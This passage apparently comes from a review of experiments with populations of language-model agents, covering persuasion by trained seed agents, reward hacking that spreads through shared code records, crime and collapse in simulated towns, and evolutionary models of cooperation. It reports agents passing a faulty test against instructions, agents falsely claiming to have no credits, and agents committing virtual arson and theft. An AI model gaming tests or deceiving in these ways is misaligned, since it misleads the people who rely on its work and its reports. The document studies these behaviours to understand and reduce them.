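A changed word can influence the next speaker only once, while an agent with a different disposition can push the group the same way in every round. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five language-model agents. The agents on a team speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 at the other's expense. The game lasts ten rounds, three of which count for several times as much as the others.

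The researchers trained a Qwen3-14B model on cooperative arguments that a larger model had written. A team of one such "seed" agent and four unmodified agents cooperated in 62.2 percent of rounds, compared with 24.8 percent without a seed. They then used the same procedure to train an agent that argued for defection, and placed it in a population of LLaMA-3.1-8B agents. Cooperation fell from 62 to 13 percent.

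A single vote could not have done this, since a team decides by majority. When the researchers let the cooperative seed announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation fell from 62 to 38 percent. With four seeds in a team of five, cooperation was 50 percent when the seeds gave no reasons and 98 percent when they could argue. Most of the influence therefore came from persuasion rather than the example of a vote.

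Having one agent in five trained for a purpose is a much larger perturbation than a rounding error. Outcomes also varied without intervention. In an abstract version of the game, LLaMA teams without a seed averaged 62 percent cooperation over five runs, with a reported spread of 26 points either way. The fall to 13 percent exceeds that spread, but a single team's result would be a poor measure of a smaller intervention's effect.

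### One accepted cheat

Agents can also pick up a behavior that nobody argued for. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular test inputs and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected.

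Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 Luna agents, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. For several models, one example was enough to lead agents to cheat, as the next table shows.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
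| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

When Luna agents had no example to copy, one sentence in the instructions raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68 (44 percent). The sentence mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

Even at that lower rate, a large team is likely to have at least one cheater in the first round. If the agents act independently, about a fifth of four-agent teams and three fifths of sixteen-agent teams would have one. After that, chance matters less, because every teammate can read the cheat in the record. So two teams with the same setup could settle into different regimes because of one agent's first submission.

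Removing the approval weakened the effect but did not end it. When the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts both as permission and as a working method. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat.

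To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw unlabeled code from six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. In the networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Part of this may have another cause, because in a separate test 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, without seeing anyone cheat.

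Cheating seemed to spread further when links ran at random across the network (34 percent) than when an agent's neighbors were also linked to one another (26 percent). Vaid notes that with only 12 networks, the design had little power to detect such a difference.

### When differences die out

Many small differences never change a token. When Islam and colleagues changed a model's input in extremely small steps, more than half of the steps left its final internal state exactly the same, while a few made it jump. Rounding errors in the early layers either vanished or grew quickly. Changes below a certain size, which depended on the input, had no effect on the output.

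Whether a small difference grows can also depend on whether the system's behavior is repetitive or chaotic. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, repeatedly fed a small model's output back to it, using settings that led either to endlessly repeating text or to chaos. Changing only how the computer grouped requests into batches altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops, but only 7 out of 192 repeating ones. In the repeating loops, slightly different histories converged again. Jones's loop passes on a weighted average of all possible tokens and keeps no growing transcript, so these proportions don't carry over to agents in conversation.

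When Shimao and colleagues cut the number of earlier arguments that committee agents could see from 15 to 3, the slope fell in all four scenarios they tested. Cutting it to one also lowered the slope in both scenarios where they tried that. Agents that see fewer old arguments have fewer chances to repeat and build on an early difference. They may also forget useful points, and the researchers did not measure whether the decisions got better or worse.

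A fresh start can remove a learned habit almost completely. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, although the new problem's record was empty. The rate was 32 percent for agents who started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Cooperation was more persistent in Hsing and colleagues' teams. A team with one seed reached 93 percent cooperation, which fell only to 64 percent after an unmodified agent replaced the seed. But the later rounds still showed the results of earlier ones, so the team had not started afresh.

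Warnings worked if they came early. With one unlabeled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message from an honest agent about the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12 agents, and two messages reduced it to 2. When the cheat was already labeled as accepted in the record, 82 percent still cheated after a warning. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them.

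The choice of model can matter more than any of these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That result may not extend to other tasks or versions. Vaid cites a study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

How agents meet also affects how far a behavior spreads. In the team game, every agent hears every argument. Hsing and colleagues also simulated 100 agents who trade food in pairs, where a minority of cooperative seeds had little effect on the rest. Late in the simulation, 18 percent of trades between unmodified agents succeeded when there were no seeds, 10 percent when a fifth of the population were seeds, and 55 percent when half were. When fewer than half were seeds, so many trades between unmodified agents failed that these agents came to expect failure before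 cooperation could spread.

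## What repeated runs of simulated agent societies found

Small accidents, such as one changed word in a committee or one accepted cheat in a team, can change what a group of agents does. If such accidents also matter in longer simulations, the same society of agents should end differently from one run to the next. Few researchers have tested this, because repeating simulations in which agents live together for days or generations takes a lot of resources. Their results seem at first to conflict on how much the outcome depends on chance.

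### Five runs of a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a donor game for 12 rounds. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, the program pairs the agents at random, and the donor in each pair decides how much to give the recipient, who gets twice that amount. Agents alternate between the two roles. Everyone ends with 10 units if nobody gives anything, while the average reaches 30,720 if every donor gives everything.

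The researchers designed the pairings to keep two agents from meeting again, so a donor cannot expect the recipient to return the favor. Giving can still benefit the donor through its reputation. A donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round gave in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. An agent that keeps everything may therefore get less from later donors.

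After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive and six new ones join. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and then each writes its own strategy. Ten of these generations make up one run, and all the agents in a run use the same model.

Vallinder and Hughes ran this simulation five times for each of three models, which newer ones have since replaced. With GPT-4o, average resources declined over the generations in all five runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then crashed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies learned to cooperate in three runs and failed to in two. The average over the five Claude runs rose steadily, so the researchers called Claude's cooperation reliable, but a tester who ran Claude once could easily have seen a failure.

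The five Claude runs had identical setups. Vallinder and Hughes say the runs used different random seeds, but they sampled the models' text at a temperature of 0.8 without fixing any seed, because some companies didn't offer that option. So nobody can replay a failed run to find out what went wrong.

Donors in the three successful runs already gave more in the first generation, averaging 50, 53 and 54 percent of their resources, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes hypothesize that a society is bound to end in mutual defection if initial cooperation falls below some threshold. If so, cooperation and defection have separate basins of attraction, and the boundary lies somewhere between 47 and 50 percent.

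Five runs are too few to test this. There are ten ways to pick two runs out of five, so even if early generosity had no effect, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten. The researchers also noticed the pattern after they knew how the runs ended. The first-generation figure is an average over a generation of play, so it already includes the agents' reactions to one another. The strategies that gave more may also have been better at withholding donations from selfish agents, in which case raising the opening donations alone might not prevent a society from failing. A direct test would restart the game many times from each run's first-generation strategies and check whether the society that started at 44 percent nearly always fails.

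It's also unclear why giving rose in the successful runs. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often wrote less generous ones. Donations could therefore drift up or down even if survival didn't depend on wealth. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this objection and includes a control without selection in its own experiment.

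In a second version of the game, donors could also spend resources to reduce a recipient's by twice as much. More of the Claude runs improved substantially in this version, though they still varied a lot. Gemini agents punished in 14 percent of their encounters and ended up poorer. These comparisons also come from five runs per model.

A Claude run cost $10.21 and a Gemini run $0.09, so a hundred Gemini runs would have cost $9. Later researchers have used more runs. In their 2026 study of large groups, Willis and colleagues averaged results over 100 runs for each game and group size. But an average can hide a split between two regimes, as with the lakes.

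### Five worlds and one representative run

In May 2026, the company Emergence AI presented a much larger simulation. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes ten agents living for 15 days in a town with more than 40 places. The agents can talk, write, vote and propose laws. They can also punch each other, steal and set fire to buildings, although the town's rules forbid it. Agents that run out of energy die. The company ran five of these worlds. In four of them, one model played all ten agents, with a different model in each world. In the fifth, the agents used a mix of the four models. The roles, rules and starting conditions were the same in all five.

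| World | Crimes | Survivors out of 10 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Stable, with 98% of votes in favor of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crime still rising on the last day |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Crime leveled off when seven agents died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | Everyone dead in about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Everyone dead within seven days |

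The story spread widely. Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), in Fortune, presented the five endings as differences between the models and did not mention repeated runs. Desmarais (2026) wrote about five separate worlds for Euronews. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents listed the experiment as *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), and Live Science was still discussing it in September, in *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction*.

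Accounts differ on how many runs the table is based on. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) write in *Guardrails Between Agents* that Emergence AI ran one world per model, five in total. In its own post, *Emergence World*, the company writes that it ran each configuration several times and drew its figures from "one representative run". In the research paper, Akkil and colleagues also report several runs per configuration, and add that the numbers varied but the general character of each world stayed the same. So there were more than five runs, but the company released logs only for the representative ones. Outsiders can therefore examine only one run per world, the number Hyland-Wood and colleagues assumed.

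Akkil and colleagues do not say in their account of the setup how many runs they did or how they chose the representative ones. If Grok worlds collapsed half the time, two runs would both collapse one time in four, and five runs would all collapse one time in 32. "Several" consistent runs could therefore be weak or fairly strong evidence that Grok worlds usually collapse, depending on how many there were. Whether two worlds have the same general character is also open to interpretation, especially for someone who has already seen how the first one ended.

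The researchers are more careful than much of the coverage. They list their reliance on single runs as a limitation and make no statistical claims about which model is better. The gap between no crimes and 683 is also large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, if the worlds were as consistent as the researchers report. But the "safest" label in Fortune's headline also depends on the measure. In the Claude world, the researchers confirmed 18 cases of agents asking others for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other world.

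Finer comparisons are much less reliable. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn bad norms from their neighbors, because Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed world but not in their own. The two Claude agents there committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. This shows that a Claude agent can break these rules. To show that its neighbors caused it, the company would need to report how often a few crimes occurred in its other all-Claude runs.

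### The same rules, from 2 crimes to 123

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the published material, because the company had not released the program, and they published the logs of every run. Their study tests CoordX, a system for enforcing rules between agents. Two of the three researchers designed its protocol, and all three designed the part that defines which actions are valid. Their main findings, about how well CoordX works, therefore need independent confirmation, but they have no obvious stake in how much identical runs differ.

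The rebuilt town has ten agents with the original profiles, but only 39 tools, and its runs last two or three simulated days. All agents use a newer Grok model because the original was no longer available. The researchers adjusted the rules until the town became violent, as the original Grok world had, so its violence doesn't confirm the original result.

The first study ran the town three times without enforcing any rules. The runs had 33, 4 and 0 crimes. The run with 33 crimes survived, and the other two collapsed, meaning that fewer than five agents were alive at the end. Agents mostly died because they stopped recharging their energy, even though they had the credits to pay for it. A tester who ran the town only once would have seen either a high-crime town that survived or a low-crime town that collapsed.

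For the second study, the researchers fixed the energy problem and compared several ways of dealing with crime. In two of them, agents could report a crime at the police station, and a proven report led to a sanction. In the witness condition, chance decided whether a true report led to a sanction. In the record condition, a signed log of every action proved all true reports. The table shows the number of crimes in each run.

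| Seed | Record condition | Witness condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 21 |
| 1 | 89 | 68 |
| 2 | 13 | 46 |
| 3 | 33 | 67 |
| 4 | 2 | 65 |
| Total | 260 | 267 |

The record would seem to cut crime by 97 percent if only seed 4 had been run, and to multiply it almost sixfold if only seed 0 had been run. Total crime across the seeds differs by less than 3 percent with and without the record.

Runs in the same row have little in common, because the seed fixes the town's random choices but not the model's. A tester who ran each condition once could have got any of 25 pairs of one record run and one witness run. The record run has fewer crimes in 14 of these pairs and more in 11, so the direction of the difference is close to chance. In 14 of the 25, one run has at least twice as many crimes as the other, so the tester would more likely than not find a large effect.

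The nearly equal totals don't show that the two conditions are equally good, either. With runs this variable, chance typically shifts the difference between two five-run averages by about 25 crimes, almost half of the average. The record could reduce or increase crime by a third and still produce totals like these. Crime counts also varied more in the runs with the record, from 2 to 123, compared with 21 to 68 in the other condition. That would matter to anyone worried about the worst case, but five runs can easily produce such a difference by chance.

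Before the main runs of the second study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues committed to the prediction that the record condition would have fewer crimes in at least three of the five pairs. It had fewer in exactly three, but the prediction would come true half the time even if the record made no difference. Fixing a test in advance keeps researchers from choosing it to fit the results, but the test can still be easy to pass. In a third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and the record condition had fewer crimes in four of five pairs. If the record made no difference, it would have fewer crimes in four or more pairs 19 percent of the time.

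The ten runs in the table are almost repeats of a single setup. Agents reported only 54 of the 527 crimes because few of them walked to the police station, so the two kinds of proof were rarely used. The conditions differed mainly in what the prompt told the agents about enforcement.

Much of the variation comes from one agent, Anchor, whose profile calls for "productive conflict" and who committed 827 of the 917 crimes in the second study. If crimes happened independently at a fixed rate, a town that averaged 53 crimes would usually stay within about 7 of that average. The standard deviations were 20 in the witness condition and 52 in the record condition. Something early in a run may determine how aggressive Anchor becomes, or each crime may make the next more likely. Attempted crimes varied just as much. In one condition of a later study, the system blocked 93 attempts in one run and between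 4 and 14 in each of the other four.

### One society run ten times

Alisch and colleagues found much more stability. Their society has 50 agents, each with a fixed written personality and a memory that grows over time. The agents can post on a public feed, send private messages or join group chats, and they have no task. Alisch and colleagues ran this world ten times from the same start and analyzed the first 56 hours, which all the runs had in common. They did not fix random seeds, but they ran the model on their own servers, so the model could not change between runs.

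All ten worlds developed in the same way. At first almost every agent was in contact with others. Then most pairs stopped talking, and contact narrowed to a small number of lasting pairs, defined as two agents in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Each world had about 81 lasting pairs out of a possible 1,225.

The researchers calculated 37 measures for each world, such as how often agents answer private messages or how likely a talking pair is to fall silent in the next hour. They called a measure stable if its standard deviation across the ten worlds was less than 71 percent of its average, and 32 of the 37 passed. This limit is generous enough that the crime counts in the witness condition of the rebuilt town would also pass, since they ranged from 21 to 68 but had a standard deviation of 38 percent of their average.

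Most of the measures varied far less than the limit allows. Of the 31 presented in detail, half had a standard deviation of 17 percent of the average or less, and the highest was 46 percent. The five that failed describe whether agents prefer partners who resemble them, for example by coming from the same region. The agents had no consistent preference, so the averages were close to zero and even small differences between worlds were large in comparison.

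Alisch and colleagues also asked whether the same two agents paired up in different worlds, and found that 23 pairs became lasting pairs in at least four of the ten worlds. To judge whether that number was high, they compared it with two chance baselines.

The simpler comparison gives every pair the same 6.6 percent chance in each world, so only 3.5 pairs would be expected to recur in four or more worlds. But some agents are more sociable than others, and two sociable agents will often end up together even without a special interest in each other. The researchers therefore also shuffled who was paired with whom, while keeping each agent's number of lasting partners in each world the same. In 400 shuffles, an average of 12.2 pairs recurred in four or more worlds, and no shuffle reached the observed 23. Sociability thus explains about half of the recurring pairs, and the rest suggest that particular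 agents tend to choose each other.

This tendency is real but small. Judging from the counts, any two of the ten worlds shared about 9 of their 81 lasting pairs, compared with 7.6 expected from sociability alone and 5.3 if all pairs were equally likely. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, 370 did so in only one. A single run is therefore a poor guide to which lasting pairs will form in another run, although it predicts their number well.

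The recurring pairs did not carry over to another model. When the researchers ran ten more worlds with the same personalities and Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more of them. If the effect had been as strong as in the original worlds, they would have expected about 3.7 such pairs, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 2 percent. They also ran five worlds with each of three other sets of personalities, using the original model, and found no excess of recurring pairs. But five worlds are too few to settle this, because the effect also disappeared when they looked at only five of the original ten worlds at a time.

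One of their results shows how a single run can mislead. In the original worlds, two agents whose first messages were unusually intense and similar in emotional tone were about 1.3 times as likely as other talking pairs to form a lasting pair in any given hour. The first Llama world seemed to confirm this, with a ratio of 1.39. Nine more Llama worlds brought the average down to 1.04, indistinguishable from no effect.

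### Which quantities repeat

The next table compares three measures from the society of Alisch and colleagues with the crime counts from the rebuilt town.

| Quantity | Runs | Average | Standard deviation | As share of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of private-message contacts that the recipient returns | 10 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 4% |
| Hourly chance that a talking pair falls silent | 10 | 0.565 | 0.037 | 7% |
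| Hourly chance that a talking pair becomes a lasting one | 10 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 21% |
| Crimes, witness condition | 5 | 53 | 20 | 38% |
| Crimes, record condition | 5 | 52 | 52 | 100% |
| Crimes, no enforcement (first study) | 3 | 12 | 18 | 146% |

The most stable quantities are averages over many agents and many hours, so one agent's unusual day hardly changes them. The hourly chance of forming a lasting pair depends on rarer events and varies more. Averaging does little to stabilize a crime count that depends mostly on one agent, however many other agents live in the town, and it can't stabilize the ending of a run, since each run either collapses or doesn't.

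The two simulations also use different models, and the agents of Alisch and colleagues cannot die, run out of anything or fail at a task, so a small difference cannot set off a collapse in their world. The contrast between stable averages and unstable endings would be more convincing if both came from the same runs. The rebuilt town offers a little evidence of this kind, because it was much easier to predict who would commit the crimes than how many there would be. Anchor committed 80 percent of the crimes without enforcement, 93 percent in the witness condition and 97 percent in the record condition, while the total for a single run ranged from 2 to 123.

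Averages over a whole society are not always stable, either. The ten Llama worlds had between 31 and 97 lasting pairs. A figure that barely changes between runs can also change greatly with the model. Agents in the original worlds averaged 3.2 lasting partners, while agents in a single world with Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 39 out of a possible 49.

Endings can be very consistent across runs. All five GPT-4o societies in the donor game lost cooperation, and if Emergence AI's account is right, its Grok worlds kept collapsing and its Claude worlds kept surviving. Similarly, a small slip makes no difference to the fishing lake if it starts with 95 tons, but the same slip can empty it if it starts with 81. Repeated endings suggest that a system is far from the border between two regimes, while varied endings, as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggest that it is close, so a single run can't show which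 case applies.

Safety tests often look for the less repeatable harms, such as a collapse or a burst of crime by one agent. Stable averages would be more useful if they could predict these endings early. Vallinder and Hughes's threshold would be such a predictor, and Akkil and colleagues think that the first week largely determines how a world will end. Both ideas came from runs whose endings the researchers already knew, so testing them would require forecasting how new runs will end.

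## How far evolutionary models match populations of language-model agents

Evolutionary models describe thresholds like Vallinder and Hughes's, below which a society of agents may be bound to end in defection. If these models fit language-model agents, a tester could calculate such thresholds and use live runs only to check them. How well they fit depends on what makes the agents change, and most groups of language models don't change the way a biological population does.

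### What would have to evolve

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) name three conditions as the basis of Darwinian change: agents vary, some are fitter than others, and successors inherit traits from their predecessors. Most evolutionary models add random mutation, and many assume that errors are independent. None of this requires genes, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an everyday version in which people try out prompts, drop the ones that do badly and copy the ones that do well.

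| Assumption | Possible counterpart in AI systems | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Successors inherit strategies | A user copies a prompt, or a company runs more copies of a model | The same prompt produces different behavior in a new setting |
| Higher payoffs lead to more copies | Users switch to a better provider, or a company replaces a model that loses money | Users stay out of habit, or nobody compares payoffs |
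| Mutation is random | A person or another model edits the prompt | The edits tend in one direction |
| Agents err independently | Each agent makes its own random draws | All copies misread the same message |

Selection of this kind happens as users and companies change their setups, perhaps over weeks or months. Five copies of a language model that discuss a question for an hour do not reproduce, so an evolutionary model applies to them only if they happen to influence one another in a way that resembles selection.

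The simplest model of selection is the *replicator dynamics*, which Foster and Young took as their starting point. If *xᵢ* is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, its rate of change is

*ẋᵢ* = *xᵢ* [(*Ax*)*ᵢ* − *xᵀAx*]

Here *A* is the table of payoffs, (*Ax*)*ᵢ* is strategy *i*'s average payoff against the current mix, and *xᵀAx* is the average payoff of the whole population, so the bracket is the strategy's advantage over the average. In the stag hunt, where *x* is the share of the population that hunts stags, the equation becomes *ẋ* = *x*(1 − *x*)(3*x* − 2). The border is again at two thirds, with a rate of +0.021 when 70 percent hunt stags and −0.048 when 60 percent do.

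*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) fills in such a payoff table with measurements. The open model Kimi K2 wrote game-playing programs that could read each other's code. Some instructions asked only for the highest payoff, some also ruled out deception, and some encouraged it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the equation gave two stable populations, one all honest and one all deceptive. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, every mix led to the type told only to maximize its payoff. No program copied another in this analysis. The equation used average payoffs from ten runs per pairing to calculate how the populations would change, so the border between the two stable populations is only as precise as those averages.

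### Conventions and committed minorities

The best match between theory and language models so far comes from a naming game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes experiments with groups of 24 copies of one model. At each step, the program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees only its own last five interactions, and its prompt doesn't mention a wider population. The agents don't die or reproduce, but as in Young's model of conventions, each responds to a small sample of recent play.

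The whole group settled on one letter with all four models in the experiment. Three took about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The rise in successful matches followed the classical theory of the naming game, in which players collect the words they hear and, once they agree on one, discard the rest.

The theory did worse at predicting which letter would win. The letters are interchangeable, so with only M and Q on the list, each should win half the time. M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. It won 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could be chance. Agents with no history showed no significant preference for either letter. The bias came from how they reacted to failure. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85 percent of the time, while one that had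 failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that all agreed on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to switch the rest to that letter.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
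| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside push. Theoretical models had put the threshold between 10 and 40 percent, and an experiment with people had found 25 percent. The results support the theoretical claim that a minority can overturn a convention, but the predicted range was too narrow for these language models. The measurements are rough because they come from ten runs per condition, or three for Llama 3. For most models the change also had to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

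In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) made it practical to simulate larger groups by not calling a model at every step. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then ran the game from those probabilities. The results closely matched runs with live models.

In small groups, chance strongly influenced which word won. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", "African" won 63 percent of runs at the smallest group size shown and all of them at the largest. Above a certain size, groups that could agree always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. One run is therefore enough to learn the outcome for a group above that size, but a tester has to know what the size is for the model and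 words being tested.

For groups above that size, Flint and colleagues could predict the winner with equations for an infinitely large population, using probabilities measured from each model. The classical theory, which gives every agent a fixed bias, was much less accurate. It fit Phi-4 best, but even there its predictions for groups of 24 were far off for five of eleven word pairs. Testing one agent could also mislead. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

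In all of these groups, any agent could meet any other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, put the same simulated agents on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. On a network with a few highly connected hubs, the median threshold was 3 percent if the committed agents sat at the hubs, 16 percent if they were placed at random and 35 percent if they had the fewest connections.

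Even with random placement, the network changed the threshold, but in different directions for different models. When each agent had four fixed neighbors instead of being able to meet everyone, the median share of agents needed to overturn the favored word fell from 17 to 12 percent for GPT-4o and rose from 24 to 31 percent for Llama 3.1. The network could also change which word the agents settled on. Large groups of GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he" when everyone could meet, but 100,000 agents always settled on "he" when each had four neighbors.

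### Larger payoffs without selection

Agents in the naming game adapt to one another, as the theory assumes. The theory fits less well when it describes a population under selection but the models stay the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a copy of itself. The aim was to keep penalties low. Mutual cooperation gave each player a penalty of 2 and mutual defection 6, while a lone defector got 0 and the other player 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000.

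Multiplying every penalty by the same factor changes only the units in standard game theory. In the replicator dynamics, it changes how fast the population moves but not where it goes. The language models did respond, in different ways. Grok 4.20 mostly defected at the smallest penalties, and its cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent across the ten factors. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the penalties grew, while Qwen3 cooperated slightly less. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate varied by only 8 percentage points. On average across the five models, play resembled permanent defection less often at larger penalties, mainly because of Grok and GPT.

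Han and colleagues compared this with an evolutionary model that moved the other way. It has 100 players, who use permanent cooperation, permanent defection, tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift. From time to time, one player compares payoffs with another and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*βλΔ*))

where *Δ* is the other player's advantage before scaling, *λ* is the factor and *β* is the intensity of selection. With *β* at 0.1, as in the main comparison, an advantage of 2 points has the following effect:

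| Factor *λ* | Chance of copying the better-paid player |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.05% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 100 | Almost 100% |

At the smallest factor, players copy almost at random, and all four strategies persist. At the largest, even a modest advantage determines who copies whom, and permanent defectors take over almost completely. Multiplying the payoffs by ten has the same effect as multiplying *β* by ten. Han and colleagues tried 80 combinations of the model's other settings, and in all of them permanent defection was more common at the largest factor than at the smallest.

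The language models had no such process to intensify. None of them copied another's strategy, and no game affected which model played the next one. The penalties reached them only as numbers in a prompt. Han and colleagues list several possible reasons for the effect, including how models represent small decimals and that the story around the game stayed the same as the penalties grew. In their account, the evolutionary model describes selection among rules, while the experiment describes agents that stay fixed. The contrast therefore doesn't refute the evolutionary model, which might still describe what happens when users choose between these five models by their results.

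The experiment does raise a problem for inheritance. Each prompt told the agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the cooperative label raised cooperation by 21 points at the eight larger factors but lowered it by 22 points at the two smallest. Qwen3 cooperated more under the selfish label at every factor. So copying a successful prompt from a game about cents into one about thousands of dollars may not reproduce the behavior that made it successful.

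### Selection or biased rewriting

Even when agents reproduce, a change over generations doesn't prove that selection caused it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* tests this with 20 agents that solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

Each agent starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer. In one market a wrong answer costs 500, while in the other mistakes are free but each token the agent writes costs 1. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program picks one of the five most profitable survivors, asks Claude to rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gives the result to a new agent. The agents never learn these rules or how well they are doing.

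A third, neutral condition has no money. Each round, the program removes two random agents and replaces them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Anything that changes consistently across these runs must come from the rewriting. The table shows averages over ten runs per condition.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
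| Mistakes cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the first market, but selection may not explain the whole rise. Accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral runs, which had no selection, possibly because Claude tends to add instructions such as working step by step when it rewrites a prompt. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, and the neutral condition replaced almost three times as many agents per round as the first market did, which gave rewriting more opportunities to raise accuracy. Rewriting therefore probably explains less than half of the rise in the first market. In the second market, selection seems to have worked against the rewriting. Accuracy ended 27 points below where it began but 57 points below the neutral runs, so a comparison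 with the starting point understates the effect of selection.

Evolutionary models usually treat mutation as random error with no preferred direction. When a language model generates the mutations, its biases can push a population toward one regime even if payoffs have no effect.

Shared ancestry also limits how much evidence one run provides. In eight of the ten runs where tokens cost money, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. The statistical tests therefore count each run as one observation.

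### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

In their 2026 study of large groups, Willis and colleagues simulated selection by users. Each of 512 users picks one of three models and asks it for either a selfish strategy or one that serves the group. After a few games, each user meets another at random and may copy that user's choice of model and attitude. The chance of copying follows the same kind of formula as in the payoff study. Users also occasionally switch at random. After 2,000 generations, the population fluctuates around an attractor.

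The users' agents play three games. In the public goods game, contributions double and everyone shares the result equally. In the collective risk game, the group gets a benefit only if at least half contribute. The third game involves a shared stock that can run out, like the lake. The table shows averages over 100 runs, with total payoffs scaled from 0 percent (the worst possible result) to 100 percent (the best).

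| Game | Cooperative users, groups of 4 | Total payoff, groups of 4 | Cooperative users, groups of 64 | Total payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

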